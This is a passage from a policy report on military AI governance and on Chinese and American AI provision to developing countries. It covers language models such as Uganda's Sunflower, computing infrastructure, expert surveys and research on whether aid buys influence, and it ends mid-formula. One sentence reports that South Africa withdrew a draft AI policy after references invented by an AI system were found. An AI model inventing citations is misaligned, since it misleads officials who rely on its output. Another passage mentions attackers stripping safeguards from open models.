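The United States launched the other initiative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, in 2023. Its endorsers accept non-binding principles on legal reviews, senior oversight, unintended bias and clearly defined uses. Working groups help them apply the principles. Austria and Germany, for example, have organised exchanges of experience on oversight, which could help a small defence ministry writing its first policy. Peru observed the inaugural meeting and later endorsed the declaration.

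In April 2025 Israel, which had recently joined, was looking forward to further meetings. Since then the United States has voted against the UN resolution, missed the Geneva talks and not endorsed the A Coruña text. These steps give a ministry reason to doubt that American-led training will continue, although they do not cancel the declaration. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) credits both initiatives with widening a debate that had centred on autonomous weapons, but notes that neither includes every country.

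### Does training make conflict less dangerous?

The most developed argument for training concerns legal review. A protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before they use it. Someone reviewing an AI targeting system needs to know how often it mistakes civilians for fighters and under what conditions. The supplier may update the software every few months, so the reviewer has to decide which updates require a new review. A ministry without trained staff will tend to rely on the supplier's assurances.

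Skilled procurement can prevent accidents before a system is bought. Pakistan warned in its submission that a system tested in one environment may fail in another. A trained buyer would therefore demand tests on local terrain and vehicles before paying. Argüello (2026), in *Capacity-Building as Risk-Reduction Infrastructure for Military AI*, regards such skills as a practical way to reduce risk. A summary of the brief, *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, recommends supplier checks, audits, incident reporting procedures and safe ways to retire a system. It also warns that a country that imports military AI can become dependent on its supplier. A contract that lets the supplier disable a radar system during a dispute would create such dependence.

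Training may also help in a crisis. An officer who knows that an AI system often misclassifies exercises as attacks has a reason to check its warning before firing. If neighbouring armies have exchanged telephone numbers through a regional course, that officer can also call the other side.

Training may make armies more willing to use AI. Some of this is intended, as Chile said that capacity building could support the lawful development and use of military AI as well as understanding of it. As with aid that improves defence but also attracts attacks, the safety benefit disappears if use grows by a larger factor than the risk of each use falls. Suppose an army uses AI in 50 operations a year, each with a 4 per cent chance of a serious accident, which gives an average of two accidents a year. If training halves the chance to 2 per cent, the average falls to 1.6 if use grows to 80 operations,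 but rises to 3 if use grows to 150.

Supporters can reply that AI sometimes replaces more dangerous methods. If the additional 100 operations would have caused four accidents without AI, using it has prevented two of them. They can also argue that arms companies will sell the systems whether or not anybody trains the buyers, so training makes each operation safer and adds few new ones. That argument is strongest for an army that has already signed a contract. For an army with no plans to buy, a course on reading treaties or questioning suppliers is safer than a demonstration of the latest targeting software.

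Military AI also poses dangers other than accidents. Pakistan argued that efficient AI could make governments more willing to use force. Training officers will not stop a president who has decided to attack, though legal training may still reduce civilian deaths in the war that follows.

The case for training is supported more by plausible reasoning than by measured results. Wars are too rare to test whether training works, so simulated crises would be more informative. Trainers could randomly choose half of a group of officers to take the course first, then give everyone a decision aid that sometimes labels a civilian bus as a military vehicle. Comparing how often each half accepts the false label would show whether the course reduces mistakes. The trainers should also ask both halves which real tasks they would now give to AI, because a course that halves the error rate could still put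 civilians in more danger if it makes officers willing to use AI for three times as many tasks.

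## What recipients use and what they say

Outsiders can rarely see whether an army or a health ministry runs a model it has downloaded. Researchers therefore estimate use indirectly, by counting downloads, asking people whether they use AI, or looking at which models local developers build on. Each method measures something different, and none measures safety.

### What the usage figures count

Hugging Face, an American website where developers publish models, shows how often people and programs downloaded each one in the past month. In 2026 Sunbird AI, a Ugandan non-profit organisation, published previews of two models for African languages there. It adapted one from Gemma 4, an open-weight model from the American company Google, and the other from Qwen3.5, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

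Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*, built on an American model, showed 426 monthly downloads on its page, and its *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B*, built on a Chinese model, showed 395. The site separately counts a compressed copy of the Qwen version, *Sunflower-Qwen3.5-9B-bnb-4bit*, which had another 62 downloads. Including that copy brings the Qwen total to 457, so which base appears more popular depends on whether it is counted. Larger comparisons of Chinese and American models have the same weakness, because a popular model circulates in many sizes and compressed copies.

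Download counts also do not measure how many people use a model. A server that fetches a model every time it restarts may account for 30 downloads a month, while a ministry may download the same model once and use it to answer 100,000 citizens. The monthly count is not broken down by country, so a high worldwide total for Qwen would not show how many Kenyans use it.

Estimates for single countries avoid some of these problems. *The Divided South*, a Chinese-language report from Fudan University in Shanghai (Cai and Guan, 2026), cites Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, which estimates that 61 per cent of people in Singapore and 54 per cent in the United Arab Emirates use generative AI. Few African countries could reach such levels soon. Cai and Guan report that about 41 per cent of people are online in Nigeria, 35 per cent in Kenya and 32 per cent in Rwanda, which limits how many can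 use a chatbot directly. More may benefit indirectly, for example when a radio station uses AI to translate a health notice. The figures for AI use do not separate Chinese from American systems.

Even with better data, the nationality of a model can be hard to define. Alibaba's research academy built SeaLLM, a model for Southeast Asian languages, on Llama 2 from the American company Meta. Researchers in Singapore built a similar model, Sailor, on the Chinese model Qwen. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma et al., 2025) describes both. An analyst would call SeaLLM Chinese and Sailor Singaporean if classifying models by developer, but SeaLLM American and Sailor Chinese if classifying them by base model. People who use an app built on either may not know who developed the model or what it was based on.

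### Uganda's Sunflower

Sunbird AI's first Sunflower models, from October 2025, are an example of a local team adapting a free foreign model. People in Uganda speak about 40 languages, and large AI companies have neglected most of them because the languages have few speakers or little text online. Akera and colleagues further trained two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, with about 14 and 32 billion parameters, on Ugandan material.

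Much of that material was not on the web. The team scanned out-of-print books and transcribed radio programmes. It extended its own collection of 25,000 translated sentences to more languages and matched Bible translations in 28 languages verse by verse, although some used archaic wording. It also trained the models to prefer correct answers to plausible errors. In one training example, the correct title for the king of Buganda, a historic kingdom within Uganda, is Kabaka, and the wrong answer is Mwami.

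The larger model translated more accurately than the alternatives in 24 of the 31 languages tested. In one example, Akera and colleagues asked in Acholi, a language of northern Uganda, how to apply for a passport. Sunflower listed the steps, while ChatGPT misread the question as one about a distance in kilometres. The developers chose the example and ran the tests themselves. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-32B* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o among the rivals in the benchmark, and Google and OpenAI have since released much stronger models. The result shows that a small team could beat the leading companies in neglected languages in 2025, but it may not hold against the newer models.

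The 2026 previews cover more of Africa, with 67 languages in the Qwen version and 69 in the Gemma version, which also accepts speech. Quality varies greatly between languages. Sunbird AI scores translations from 0 to 1 by how closely their sequences of letters match a reference translation, and the Qwen version averages 0.67 for Swahili, 0.56 for Luganda and 0.16 for Dinka, a major language of South Sudan. When the Gemma version transcribes speech, it makes about one error for every six words of Swahili and one for every two words of Luganda. Mistakes such as naming the wrong river bank in a flood warning could do more harm than giving no warning. Sunbird AI advises having a speaker check output in the weakest languages, since errors there can sound fluent.

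The two previews also show that Sunbird AI can change its base model. It could reuse its texts, recordings and test sentences because it holds them itself, but it had to repeat the training in several stages. Developers would also have to adjust any app built on one version to work with the other. For instance, the Gemma version expects a translation request to name both languages, while the Qwen version needs only the target language. The Qwen version scores higher in most languages, but it is also the larger model, so the difference in scores does not measure how much quality is lost by switching.

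The cost of moving to another base model depends largely on who owns the data. Suppose a language team has spent $300,000 on collecting and checking text, $50,000 on training and $30,000 on testing. If the team keeps the data, it only has to repeat the training and testing, which costs about $80,000. If a former partner keeps the data, the team also has to collect and check the text again and pays $380,000.

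### SEA-LION and LaoAI

AI Singapore, a national programme, develops the SEA-LION model for 11 Southeast Asian languages, including Indonesian, Thai, Burmese, Khmer and Lao. Like Sunbird AI, it further trains an existing model on regional text. It also enlarged the model's vocabulary so that processing scripts such as Thai takes fewer steps. Akera and colleagues report that a version with 27 billion parameters competes with much larger models and can run on limited hardware.

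Earlier versions of SEA-LION used Meta's Llama as a base, and a more recent one uses Qwen. Singapore could make that change because it has the specialists to retrain and test a model. The consultancy Oxford Insights ranks it seventh in the world for government AI readiness, and Cai and Guan put its number of AI researchers at 109.5 per 100,000 people. A neighbouring country that uses SEA-LION benefits from these skills without acquiring them. That country depends less on American or Chinese developers but relies on Singapore to keep its language in the next version.

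A joint centre with China supported Laos's own model, LaoAI. The centre gives Lao specialists an experienced partner with hardware, but it also makes the model's future depend on how the two governments divided the work. If Laos has the Lao text and people who can train a model, it could move to another base model, as Sunbird AI did. If the Chinese partner has these instead, a dispute could leave Laos with a model it can run but not improve.

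SEA-LION and Sailor also cover Lao, so Laos would lose less if the joint project ended. To estimate how much less, Lao officials could give all three models the same government letters, clinic notes and weather warnings, and ask Lao speakers to grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

| | Sunflower | SEA-LION | LaoAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Ugandan non-profit | Singapore's national AI programme | Lao institutions with a China-Laos centre |
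| Weights | Free to download under an open licence | Free to download | Control depends on the joint project's terms |
| Training data | Collected largely by the local team | Regional collections managed from Singapore | Lao text; ownership depends on the project's terms |
| Compute to run it | From an ordinary computer to a data-centre chip, depending on the version | Data-centre chip for the 27-billion-parameter version | Infrastructure that the two governments are developing together |
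| Skills | In Uganda | In Singapore; neighbours rely on them | Shared with Chinese partners |
| Main cost of changing base or partner | Retraining and testing | Retraining and testing; neighbours wait for Singapore | Possibly new data and staff as well |

### Where the computers are

All three projects need computers, and most of the world's AI hardware is in a few countries. Cai and Guan use June 2026 counts from the website Data Center Map. The United States has 4,438 data centres, Germany and Britain have about 500 each, and China has 369. Africa has 260, less than 6 per cent of the American number. About a quarter of these are in South Africa, while Kenya has 19 and Rwanda has three.

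These data centre counts are a poor measure of AI capacity because they give a small server room the same weight as a building full of AI chips. India has 296 data centres and China has only a quarter more, yet China produces far more of the leading models. Sources also differ in what they include, and Stanford's index counts more than 5,400 data centres in the United States alone. The number of AI chips would be more informative, but few governments publish it. India's national AI programme has deployed over 38,000, according to Cai and Guan.

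Investment gives some idea of who will own future capacity. Private investors put $344.7 billion into AI worldwide in 2025, of which $285.9 billion, or 83 per cent, went to the United States and $12.4 billion to China. These figures exclude state spending, so they probably understate China's investment.

A data centre in a developing country may belong to a foreign company. Cai and Guan report that Microsoft is expanding its cloud business in South Africa, Kenya and Indonesia, while Huawei and Alibaba offer computing in Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa. A foreign company's data centre in Nairobi can keep Kenyan records inside the country and answer requests faster than one in Europe, but the company or its home government may be able to cut off Kenyan users.

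Building a domestic alternative is expensive. A data centre in Nigeria costs about $15 million per megawatt of capacity to build, and it then needs reliable electricity, cooling and trained operators. Cai and Guan suggest that neighbouring countries share the cost through regional centres, each with at least 10,000 advanced chips. The members would have to agree on how to divide the computing time.

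A free model may still need a foreign cloud. The larger original version of Sunflower, a Ugandan model, has 33 billion parameters. At two bytes each, they take up 66 gigabytes, far more than an office computer's graphics card can hold. Developers can compress a model by storing each parameter less precisely. The compressed version of Sunflower built on China's Qwen3.5 is a 7.9-gigabyte download, and a Ugandan student can run it for free on a basic chip through Colab, an online service from the American company Google.

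Some versions run without the cloud. Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-14B-GGUF* runs on an ordinary processor, with some loss of precision. That could suit a clinic with one nurse asking questions, but a national helpline with thousands of callers needs faster machines that are always on. Renting one data-centre chip at $2 an hour costs $17,520 a year, and the helpline would need a second as a backup. The model is free, but the service would cost about $35,000 a year before salaries, probably payable to a foreign company.

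If its cloud company closed the account, the helpline could copy the weights to another company's machines and keep using the same model, which it could not do with a hosted model.

Licences can restrict use as well. Cai and Guan note that Meta's licence for Llama limits commercial services with more than 700 million monthly users, that DeepSeek uses a standard licence with few conditions, and that Qwen's terms vary by version. The Llama limit doesn't affect a Rwandan clinic, but a ministry planning to adapt Qwen has more reason to check the licence, because a later version may have different terms from the one the ministry's developers know.

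### Different countries need different help

*Closing the Adoption Gap* (2026), by the American think tank New America, examines what besides technical capability promotes or inhibits the adoption of AI in developing countries. Cai and Guan approach the same problem by comparing governments, grouping countries by their capacity, which includes hardware, research, capital, skills and regulators, and by their governments' main goals for AI policy.

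| Group | Examples (rank for government AI readiness; number of data centres) | Main aim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development first | Kenya (68th; 19), Rwanda (74th; 3) | Better farming, health care and schooling | Plans without the money, staff or computers to carry them out |
| Balancing outside rules | Malaysia (38th; 115), Philippines (43rd; 44) | Flexibility through regional guidelines | Guidelines that members need not follow |
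| Seeking sovereignty | India (27th; 296), Saudi Arabia (15th; 60) | Domestic capacity and a say in global rules | Reliance on foreign chips and leading models |
| Relying on outside frameworks | Cambodia (118th; 10), Fiji (108th; no count) | Basic rules and support from partners | Dependence for technology, money and rules together |

The grouping helps explain why the same gift can be valuable in one country and nearly useless in another. India has engineers who can adapt an open model and a market large enough to attract rival suppliers, so open weights give it another option. In Cambodia, most AI products come from Chinese and Japanese companies, which leaves the government little room to regulate how those companies handle data. Cambodia may need someone who can understand the suppliers' contracts before open weights would be of much use.

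The boundaries are partly a matter of judgement. Cai and Guan discuss about 22 countries and territories out of more than 150 developing economies, and their indicators come from different years. Countries can also raise their readiness scores by producing policy documents. Egypt received full marks for policy capacity but ranks 86th for innovation and has 13 data centres. South Africa published a draft national AI policy in April 2026, then withdrew it after readers found references that an AI system had invented.

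Cai and Guan recommend that governments put "no lock-in" terms into contracts with Chinese, American and European suppliers alike. These terms should let recipients move their data, connect other companies' software, inspect the terms for model weights and leave without losing the service. The contracts should also cover spare parts and training for local engineers. For the least developed countries, they propose that each have three to five certified technical regulators within three years. That is a small number, but even one competent official who reviews contracts before they are signed could prevent years of dependence.

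The advice is notable because it comes from a Chinese university with close links to the country's AI diplomacy. Cai and Guan say China attracts developing countries with affordable infrastructure and open models, but they want the dependence this creates to be assessed case by case. Their colleague Yao also warns that equipment sales, platform access and short courses are not enough, and says cooperation should leave countries able to develop AI themselves.

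### What experts told the UN University

Stinckwich and colleagues at the United Nations University asked people what they expect from AI as a digital public good. The study, funded by the Asian Development Bank and published in June 2026, began with an expert workshop in New York in July 2025 and a review of research, policies and licences. The researchers then interviewed 20 specialists and used the answers to design a survey, which 37 people completed. Participants came from richer and poorer countries and worked in government, technology, universities, companies and civil society.

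The literature review found that open systems can save money and allow local adaptation, but only where institutions can run and maintain them. It also identified a newer threat to open software. Programmers increasingly let AI agents choose and combine free components, so they may never visit a project's website or contact its maintainers. Maintainers who earn money from that contact lose income, and fewer of them may continue, though so far this is an economic model's prediction. If it is right, small projects for developing countries would be especially exposed. Abandoned software is a security risk because nobody fixes its flaws.

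Interviewees most often cited lower costs and wider access as benefits. Participants from developing countries hoped to skip stages of technological development and spend public money more efficiently. Those from richer countries placed more emphasis on open research as a counterweight to private laboratories. A government policy official said that AI would be useless to Cambodians unless it worked in Khmer.

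Experts also differed on the risks. Those in richer countries worried about the power of a few companies and about deepfakes and scams, while those in developing countries spoke of small languages with no commercial value and of projects that no government would maintain. One official feared that people who grew comfortable with an imported system would stop improving their own skills. Five of the 20 interviewees, including an official from a developing country, warned that attackers could remove the safeguards from open models and use the models for cyberattacks, weapons or misinformation.

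Survey respondents rated the importance of several qualities from 1 to 5. Access without third-party interference scored highest, at 4.70, and being free of charge scored lowest, at 4.03. Respondents from countries less prepared for AI cared significantly more about price. Ratings for "open source" tended to fall as ratings for public benefit rose, which Stinckwich and colleagues interpret as a tension between maximum openness and safe results.

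That interpretation is fragile because there were only 37 respondents. In a sample this small, a correlation has to exceed about 0.32 in either direction to be statistically significant by the usual standard. If 18 respondents came from less prepared countries, one of them changing a rating from 5 to 1 would lower that group's average by 0.22. The researchers also chose participants for their knowledge of AI, so the answers show what informed people disagree about, but not how common each view is among officials, let alone farmers or nurses.

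Interviewees in developing countries favoured UN-led international standards that they could adapt at home without paying to write their own from scratch. They preferred to begin with a short list of forbidden uses and add rules as dangers appeared. Experts interviewed in richer countries preferred to start with local experiments and turn the lessons into wider standards later. A provider that offers a ready-made rulebook may therefore find more takers in poorer countries, where officials are also least able to check whether the rules favour the provider.

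### Is security a reason for wanting AI?

The UN University's interviewees did not name security among the main benefits of open AI. They discussed attacks and weapons as risks of it. Akera and colleagues say they built Sunflower to overcome language barriers. Cai and Guan observe that many developing countries care less about catastrophic failures of advanced models than about farm warnings, public health, schooling and digital identity.

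Some of these wishes concern security in a broader sense. Fiji uses AI mainly for disaster warnings, climate adaptation and public health, often with technical support from UN agencies and regional projects. In Malaysia, security means control over data. Yao reports that its national AI platform adapted open models from the Chinese company Z.ai to keep the country's data secure and the platform autonomous.

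We can learn little from opinion polls about which foreign suppliers people trust. According to Stanford's 2025 index, as cited by Cai and Guan, about 80 per cent of Indonesians view AI positively, the second-highest share after China's among the countries listed. But someone can like AI and still distrust a system from Beijing or Washington, or trust a company with homework questions but not with medical records. A more useful survey would ask officials to choose between pairs of systems that differ only in the supplier's country, the price or where the data are stored. Their choices would show how much extra they would pay for a supplier they trust.

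Chinese and American programmes both cite security, but the reasons recipients give suggest that few accept AI to make other countries safer. They are more likely to cooperate on a danger their own citizens already face. Online fraud is one, as the Thai prime minister's request in Shanghai showed. A model that warns people in Khmer or Luganda about a new scam would protect them, and their reports could help police abroad trace the gang behind it.

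## Does provision buy influence?

A government that accepts AI to protect its own citizens may still give the provider something in return, such as a vote at the United Nations or the contract for its next data centre. A provider has influence if a recipient does something the provider wants and that the recipient would not otherwise have done. The second condition is harder to establish, because governments that already agree with each other are also more likely to share technology.

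### What influence would look like

Researchers can look for influence in several kinds of behaviour, but a recipient may have had its own reasons for each of them.

| Behaviour | Possible sign of influence | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| UN votes | The recipient moves towards the provider's position after aid begins | The two governments already agreed, or the agenda changed |
| Technical standards | The recipient backs the provider's proposal at a standards body | The proposal suits equipment the recipient already owns |
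| Laws | The recipient copies the provider's rules | Local politicians wanted the same powers |
| Contracts | The provider's companies win later orders | Their offers were cheaper or better |
| Public opinion | Approval of the provider rises after a project | Other news improved the provider's image |
| Concessions under threat | The recipient changes a policy after the provider threatens to withdraw something | The recipient was already planning the change |

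UN decisions on civilian AI have so far provided little evidence of whether provision buys influence. Both the American and the Chinese resolutions of 2024 passed by consensus, and China was one of the 123 co-sponsors of the American text (Fortune, 2024). China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the two resolutions complementary, and countries could support both without choosing a side. Contested votes are more informative. The resolution on military AI passed in committee in November 2025 although the United States opposed it, so American aid and trade had not bought enough votes to stop it.

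Similar laws can also be misleading evidence of influence. India and Indonesia, both democracies, increasingly shut down the internet or block content, as authoritarian governments do. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu 2026), an essay for the American think tank Carnegie, attributes the spread of such controls mainly to domestic politics rather than blind copying of China. Concessions under threat would be the clearest evidence, but governments usually keep threats private, and a recipient that expects a threat may concede before anyone makes one.

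### How a gift could become influence

Gratitude is the simplest way provision could buy influence. People who benefit from a project may think better of the country that paid for it, and officials who enjoyed a training course may listen more sympathetically to their hosts. AidData's *Belt and Road Reboot*, a study of Chinese development finance, describes how Beijing tries to win support with scholarships, trips for journalists, and training that exposes foreign officials to its policy positions. But people can only be grateful to a donor they know about. A family in Djibouti that hears a flood warning on the radio may not know that Chinese software produced it.

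Dependence on a provider can give its home country influence even without goodwill. Suppose a tax office runs its public helpline on a hosted Chinese model and would need a year to replace it. The foreign minister might avoid criticising China during that year even if no Chinese official has mentioned the helpline. This influence is weaker when changing provider is easier. Uganda's Sunbird AI could change provider fairly easily because it held its own training data.

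A provider may also control a chokepoint, a part of a network that others cannot easily go around. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman distinguish two powers this gives a state, the power to watch what passes through and the power to shut others out. The company that runs a hosted model has both, and its government may be able to use them. A government that controls exports of advanced chips can shut buyers out but learns less about what they do with the chips they have. A developer has neither power over downloaded copies of its model.

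Those copies can still reflect the provider's values. Basu warns that a language model from a Chinese company might censor material about the right to protest wherever people use it. This would not require a threat or an internet connection to China. The effect would vary by language, as it did in American tests of one Chinese model, and local developers can retrain downloaded models. A biased answer also does not show that anyone believed it. To measure influence on opinion, a researcher would have to compare the views of people who had used different models, ideally assigned at random.

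### What the providers want

Basu argues that China is moving from exporting equipment to rewriting the rules for AI. In this account, data centres and training expand China's material power, while its diplomacy at the UN makes state control of AI more legitimate. China and Zambia already lead a "Group of Friends" on AI capacity building, made up of about eighty countries and UN bodies. Basu expects China to use its new organisation, WAICO, similarly, to settle members' positions before UN negotiations begin.

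Schaefer, in DigiChina's forum, likewise saw WAICO as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. She said China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations had mostly disappointed, but thought countries priced out of the best American models would find this offer more attractive than most. Johanna Costigan, the forum's editor-at-large, expected Chinese promises of equality and respect for other cultures to fail when they conflicted with Beijing's politics. Her example was Taiwan, which is building a language model on its own government data and minority languages to reduce its dependence on Chinese models. She found it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project.

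American officials have been more direct. "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack," the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said in New Delhi in February 2026, in remarks that Basu quotes. He meant the whole stack, from chips upwards. The American export programme serves this aim, and Basu notes that the administration's AI Action Plan has little diplomatic content beyond countering Chinese influence in international bodies. Both governments want other countries to build on their technology. They differ more in how they describe this aim, since China speaks of equality and the United States of winning a competition.

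The Chinese government has an answer to its critics. Fu told the Group of Friends that AI must not "become a game for rich countries and rich people", according to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language. Xi said in Shanghai that AI should not undermine the cultural uniqueness of other nations. These statements are weak evidence of how China will behave. The models that Chinese companies have already published support the statements better, because Beijing cannot take the models back. American officials can reply that a buyer who pays for a system is free to compare offers and owes the seller no political favour. That reply is less convincing when the seller's government also threatens its customers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute argues that American coercion may drive potential partners to build their own systems or buy Chinese ones.

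Few recipients seem to have accepted either government's programme as a whole. Basu found in May 2026 that developing countries used Chinese AI products selectively and attended Chinese seminars, but had not endorsed China's vision or its proposed institutions. Part of that finding was soon out of date, because 38 countries had joined WAICO by November. But countries give up little by joining an organisation that promises access to technology, and several members also work with American companies. Members would show endorsement more clearly if they defended a Chinese proposal at the UN that brought them no technology.

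### Aid that follows votes and aid that changes them

The nearest statistical evidence comes from studies of ordinary aid, such as roads, clinics and loans, rather than of donated AI. The largest AI programmes began in 2024 or later, so any study of their effect on votes would have only a few years of data.

An influential study, *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (Kuziemko and Werker, 2006), used American records from 1946 to 2001 to compare the aid developing countries received while on the UN Security Council with the aid they received in other years. The comparison is possible because ten of the council's 15 members serve for two years and then have to leave. American aid rose by 59 per cent during a term, and UN aid rose by 8 per cent. Most of the increase in UN aid seems to have come through UNICEF, over which the United States has long had great control.

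The timing makes explanations other than an attempt to buy support unlikely. Aid rose in the year a country was elected to the council, stayed high for the two-year term and fell back almost immediately after. If membership had only drawn attention to the country's poverty, some of the extra aid should have continued. The increase was also larger in years with major international events, when each vote mattered more. This is strong evidence that the United States tried to buy support, but Kuziemko and Werker measured aid, not whether members changed their votes. The pressure sometimes failed, as when Yemen refused to support the use of force against Iraq before the 1991 Gulf War and the United States cut its aid.

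China appears to reward agreement over a longer period. *Apples and Dragon Fruits* (Dreher, Fuchs and colleagues, 2016) recorded Chinese finance for African countries from 2000 to 2013 and separated aid on generous terms from more commercial lending. Countries whose voting similarity with China was 0.1 higher, or roughly one more agreement in every ten votes, received 51 per cent more in Chinese grants. Commercial finance depended more on trade, oil and the borrower's existing debts. African countries received about 98 per cent less in Chinese grants while they sat on the Security Council, the reverse of the American pattern. Dreher and colleagues suspect that China was punishing governments that did favours for the West. Western donors also gave more aid to countries that voted with them, at least on human rights.

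The 51 per cent figure describes aid going to countries that were already friendly to China. Suppose ten friendly countries vote with China 80 per cent of the time and ten others do so 60 per cent of the time, and China gives grants only to the first ten. Recipients will vote with China more often than other countries even if the grants never change a vote. To find out whether aid makes countries friendlier, researchers have to look for changes in their votes that would not have happened without it.

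The order of events does not always show whether aid bought influence. Chad restored diplomatic relations with China in August 2006, and so gave up recognising Taiwan. In the records that Dreher and colleagues used, it received its first Chinese finance only after that. But if Chad switched because it expected the money, China still bought a valuable concession, even though it paid afterwards.

Rotating offices, such as the chairs of ASEAN and the African Union, help here too, because a country's turn does not depend on how much it likes the donor. Chen's *Strategies of a Rising Power* finds that governments that took the chair received seven times more commitments from Chinese government agencies than those that did not. This pattern appeared only when the lender and the borrower both had links to their governments. Xi promised both groups AI cooperation centres, so researchers could check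 whether Chinese AI gifts go disproportionately to whichever country holds the chair.

There is some evidence that Chinese money changes how recipients vote at the UN. Ren and Wagner (2022), in *Hidden Strings Attached?*, found that China's commercially oriented finance brought recipients' positions in the General Assembly closer to China's. The effect was strong in democracies but absent in autocracies. If AI deals work the same way, sales of cloud services to democracies may win China more votes than gifts to governments that already agree with it.

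Dependence can also weaken the provider's position. *Shifting political influence?* (Steinwand 2024) studied debts and UN votes between 1990 and 2020 and found that countries heavily indebted to China moved away from its positions when they defaulted. Steinwand argues that this is because China rarely writes off debts, so a government in crisis has to win over Western lenders. The political effect of dependence may therefore vary with who offers help in a crisis. A ministry whose Chinese AI supplier left it with a failing system might turn to an American supplier, and the reverse could happen just as easily.

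Donors can also gain votes for themselves. States that provide more foreign aid are more likely to win election to the UN Security Council, according to *Foreign aid provision and election to the United Nations Security Council* (2025). But generous donors tend to be rich and to have many embassies, which can help a campaign regardless of aid.

### Does the public notice?

Studies of public opinion have produced conflicting results. *Foreign Aid and Soft Power* (Blair, Marty and Roessler, 2021) combined surveys from 38 African countries with the locations of Chinese and American projects. Its method, spatial difference-in-differences, usually compares people near existing projects with people near places that get a project later, which helps separate a project's effect from the character of the places donors choose. Chinese aid did not increase support for China among the people it reached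 and may have reduced it, while American aid appeared to increase support for the United States. Chinese aid improved opinions of Britain, France and other former colonial powers.

Chinese projects did better in a larger study, *Can Aid Buy Foreign Public Support?* (Wellner, Dreher and colleagues, 2022), which used interviews with more than 1.5 million people in 126 countries between 2006 and 2017. To estimate the immediate effect, the study compared people interviewed in the 30 days before an event, such as the completion of a project, with people interviewed in the 30 days after. For the longer term, it used changes in China's output of steel and other building materials, which affect how many projects China can supply but have little to do with local opinion of China. Completing one more project raised approval of the Chinese government in the recipient country by over 3 percentage points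 in the short run, but by only 0.2 points in the longer run. A survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it would be too small to detect the longer-term change.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. In the version published in 2025, Wellner and colleagues report that the longer-run gain was smaller among people living near a completed project, the group Blair and colleagues concentrated on. Neighbours put up with noise, traffic and disputes over jobs, while people elsewhere see the opening ceremony on television. A downloadable language model requires no building site that would disturb neighbours, but it also offers little to show at a ceremony. Donated AI may therefore affect public opinion less than a new hospital does, for better or worse.

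Studies in Africa and Latin America give little support to the fear that Chinese aid turns people against democracy. Blair and colleagues found that it did not weaken Africans' commitment to values such as the importance of elections and may have strengthened it. *Chinese aid and democratic values in Latin America* (Freytag, Kautz and Wolf, 2024) likewise found no negative effect on attitudes to democracy in 18 countries. However, these results are weak evidence about the effects of a chatbot that millions of people consult every day, because a chatbot, unlike a road, answers questions about politics.

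### Surveillance exports

The closest statistical study of AI itself, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), examines sales of facial-recognition systems and related products that governments can use to watch people. The researchers used software to find deals in company announcements and news reports, and a person checked each one. They recorded 1,488 deals among the 100 largest economies between 2008 and 2021. China made 238 of them, with 83 countries, and the United States made 211, with 57.

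American sales of surveillance AI went mainly to mature democracies, while China's were split almost equally between mature democracies and other countries. Rich countries buy more technology of every kind, so Beraja and colleagues compared surveillance AI with other advanced exports, such as robots and genomic products. Relative to those exports, China was 22 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. The plausible range is about 2 to 42 points, so the direction is clearer than the size. The American figure was close to zero.

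Companies might conceal embarrassing sales, and American companies have more reason to do so, but Beraja and colleagues got similar results when they left the United States out of their comparison between China and other exporters. Three of the 23 American companies in the data announced limits on such sales, beginning with Microsoft in 2018. Those limits do not explain the difference either, because American exports showed no greater preference for autocracies before 2018.

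Purchases also followed unrest. When protests and other conflict rose by one standard deviation in an autocracy or weak democracy, the chance that it bought Chinese surveillance AI in the same year rose by 7 to 10 percentage points, depending on which other factors the estimate controlled for. The lower estimate is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the higher one barely is. Imports had not been rising before the unrest, and Beraja and colleagues found no similar increase in purchases from the United States or in purchases by mature democracies.

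The political consequences are less certain. Election quality fell in countries that bought Chinese systems during unrest, but it also fell in those that bought American ones, though that estimate was less precise. Beraja and colleagues think a government's attempt to tighten its control could explain both the purchases and the decline, and they do not claim that the technology caused the decline. Of 21 undemocratic countries that bought an above-average amount of Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, one later became a consolidated democracy, compared with five of the 23 that bought less. If the purchases made no difference, a gap at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 11 per cent of the time.

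Under the definition of influence used here, these sales are weaker evidence of Chinese influence than they first appear, because a government that buys cameras after a riot is getting something it already wanted. The danger is that the supplier makes repression easier, whether or not the buyer does anything for China in return. Countries that received more Chinese aid were also no more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI, though the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a moderate effect.

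The results carry over only partly to the resources that donors give away. A surveillance company chooses its customers, sends engineers and sells a product designed for watching people, whereas a company that publishes a language model does not know who will download it, and most uses have nothing to do with the police. But an interior ministry could use the same model to sort through citizens' messages. Following the study, researchers could look for this by counting police tenders for systems built on open models before and after periods of unrest, and comparing autocracies with democracies. Training could support surveillance or limit it, since a course for police might teach them to analyse crowds or to protect personal data. In all these cases, the recipient government's aims probably matter more than where the technology came from.

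### Influence and safety together

Competition for influence can give a provider a reason to reduce risks, although people who find evidence of influence often treat it as evidence that a security benefit is false. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group argued in DigiChina's forum that as Chinese models approach the best in the world, China's leaders have more reason to show foreign audiences that they too are concerned about safety, especially where they hope to win users. It is uncertain whether they will act on this, but a provider that wants to look responsible may test its models more carefully than one that does not.

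China's weather system in Djibouti is a case in which both effects could occur. Suppose that Djibouti's old warning methods prevented one death in an average flood and the new system prevents three. Djibouti then relies on China for satellite data and repairs, and Chinese diplomats gain some leverage. Let c be the chance that China has suspended the service when a flood comes. If Djibouti has dismantled its old methods, the new system still saves more lives on average as long as

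3(1 − c) > 1,

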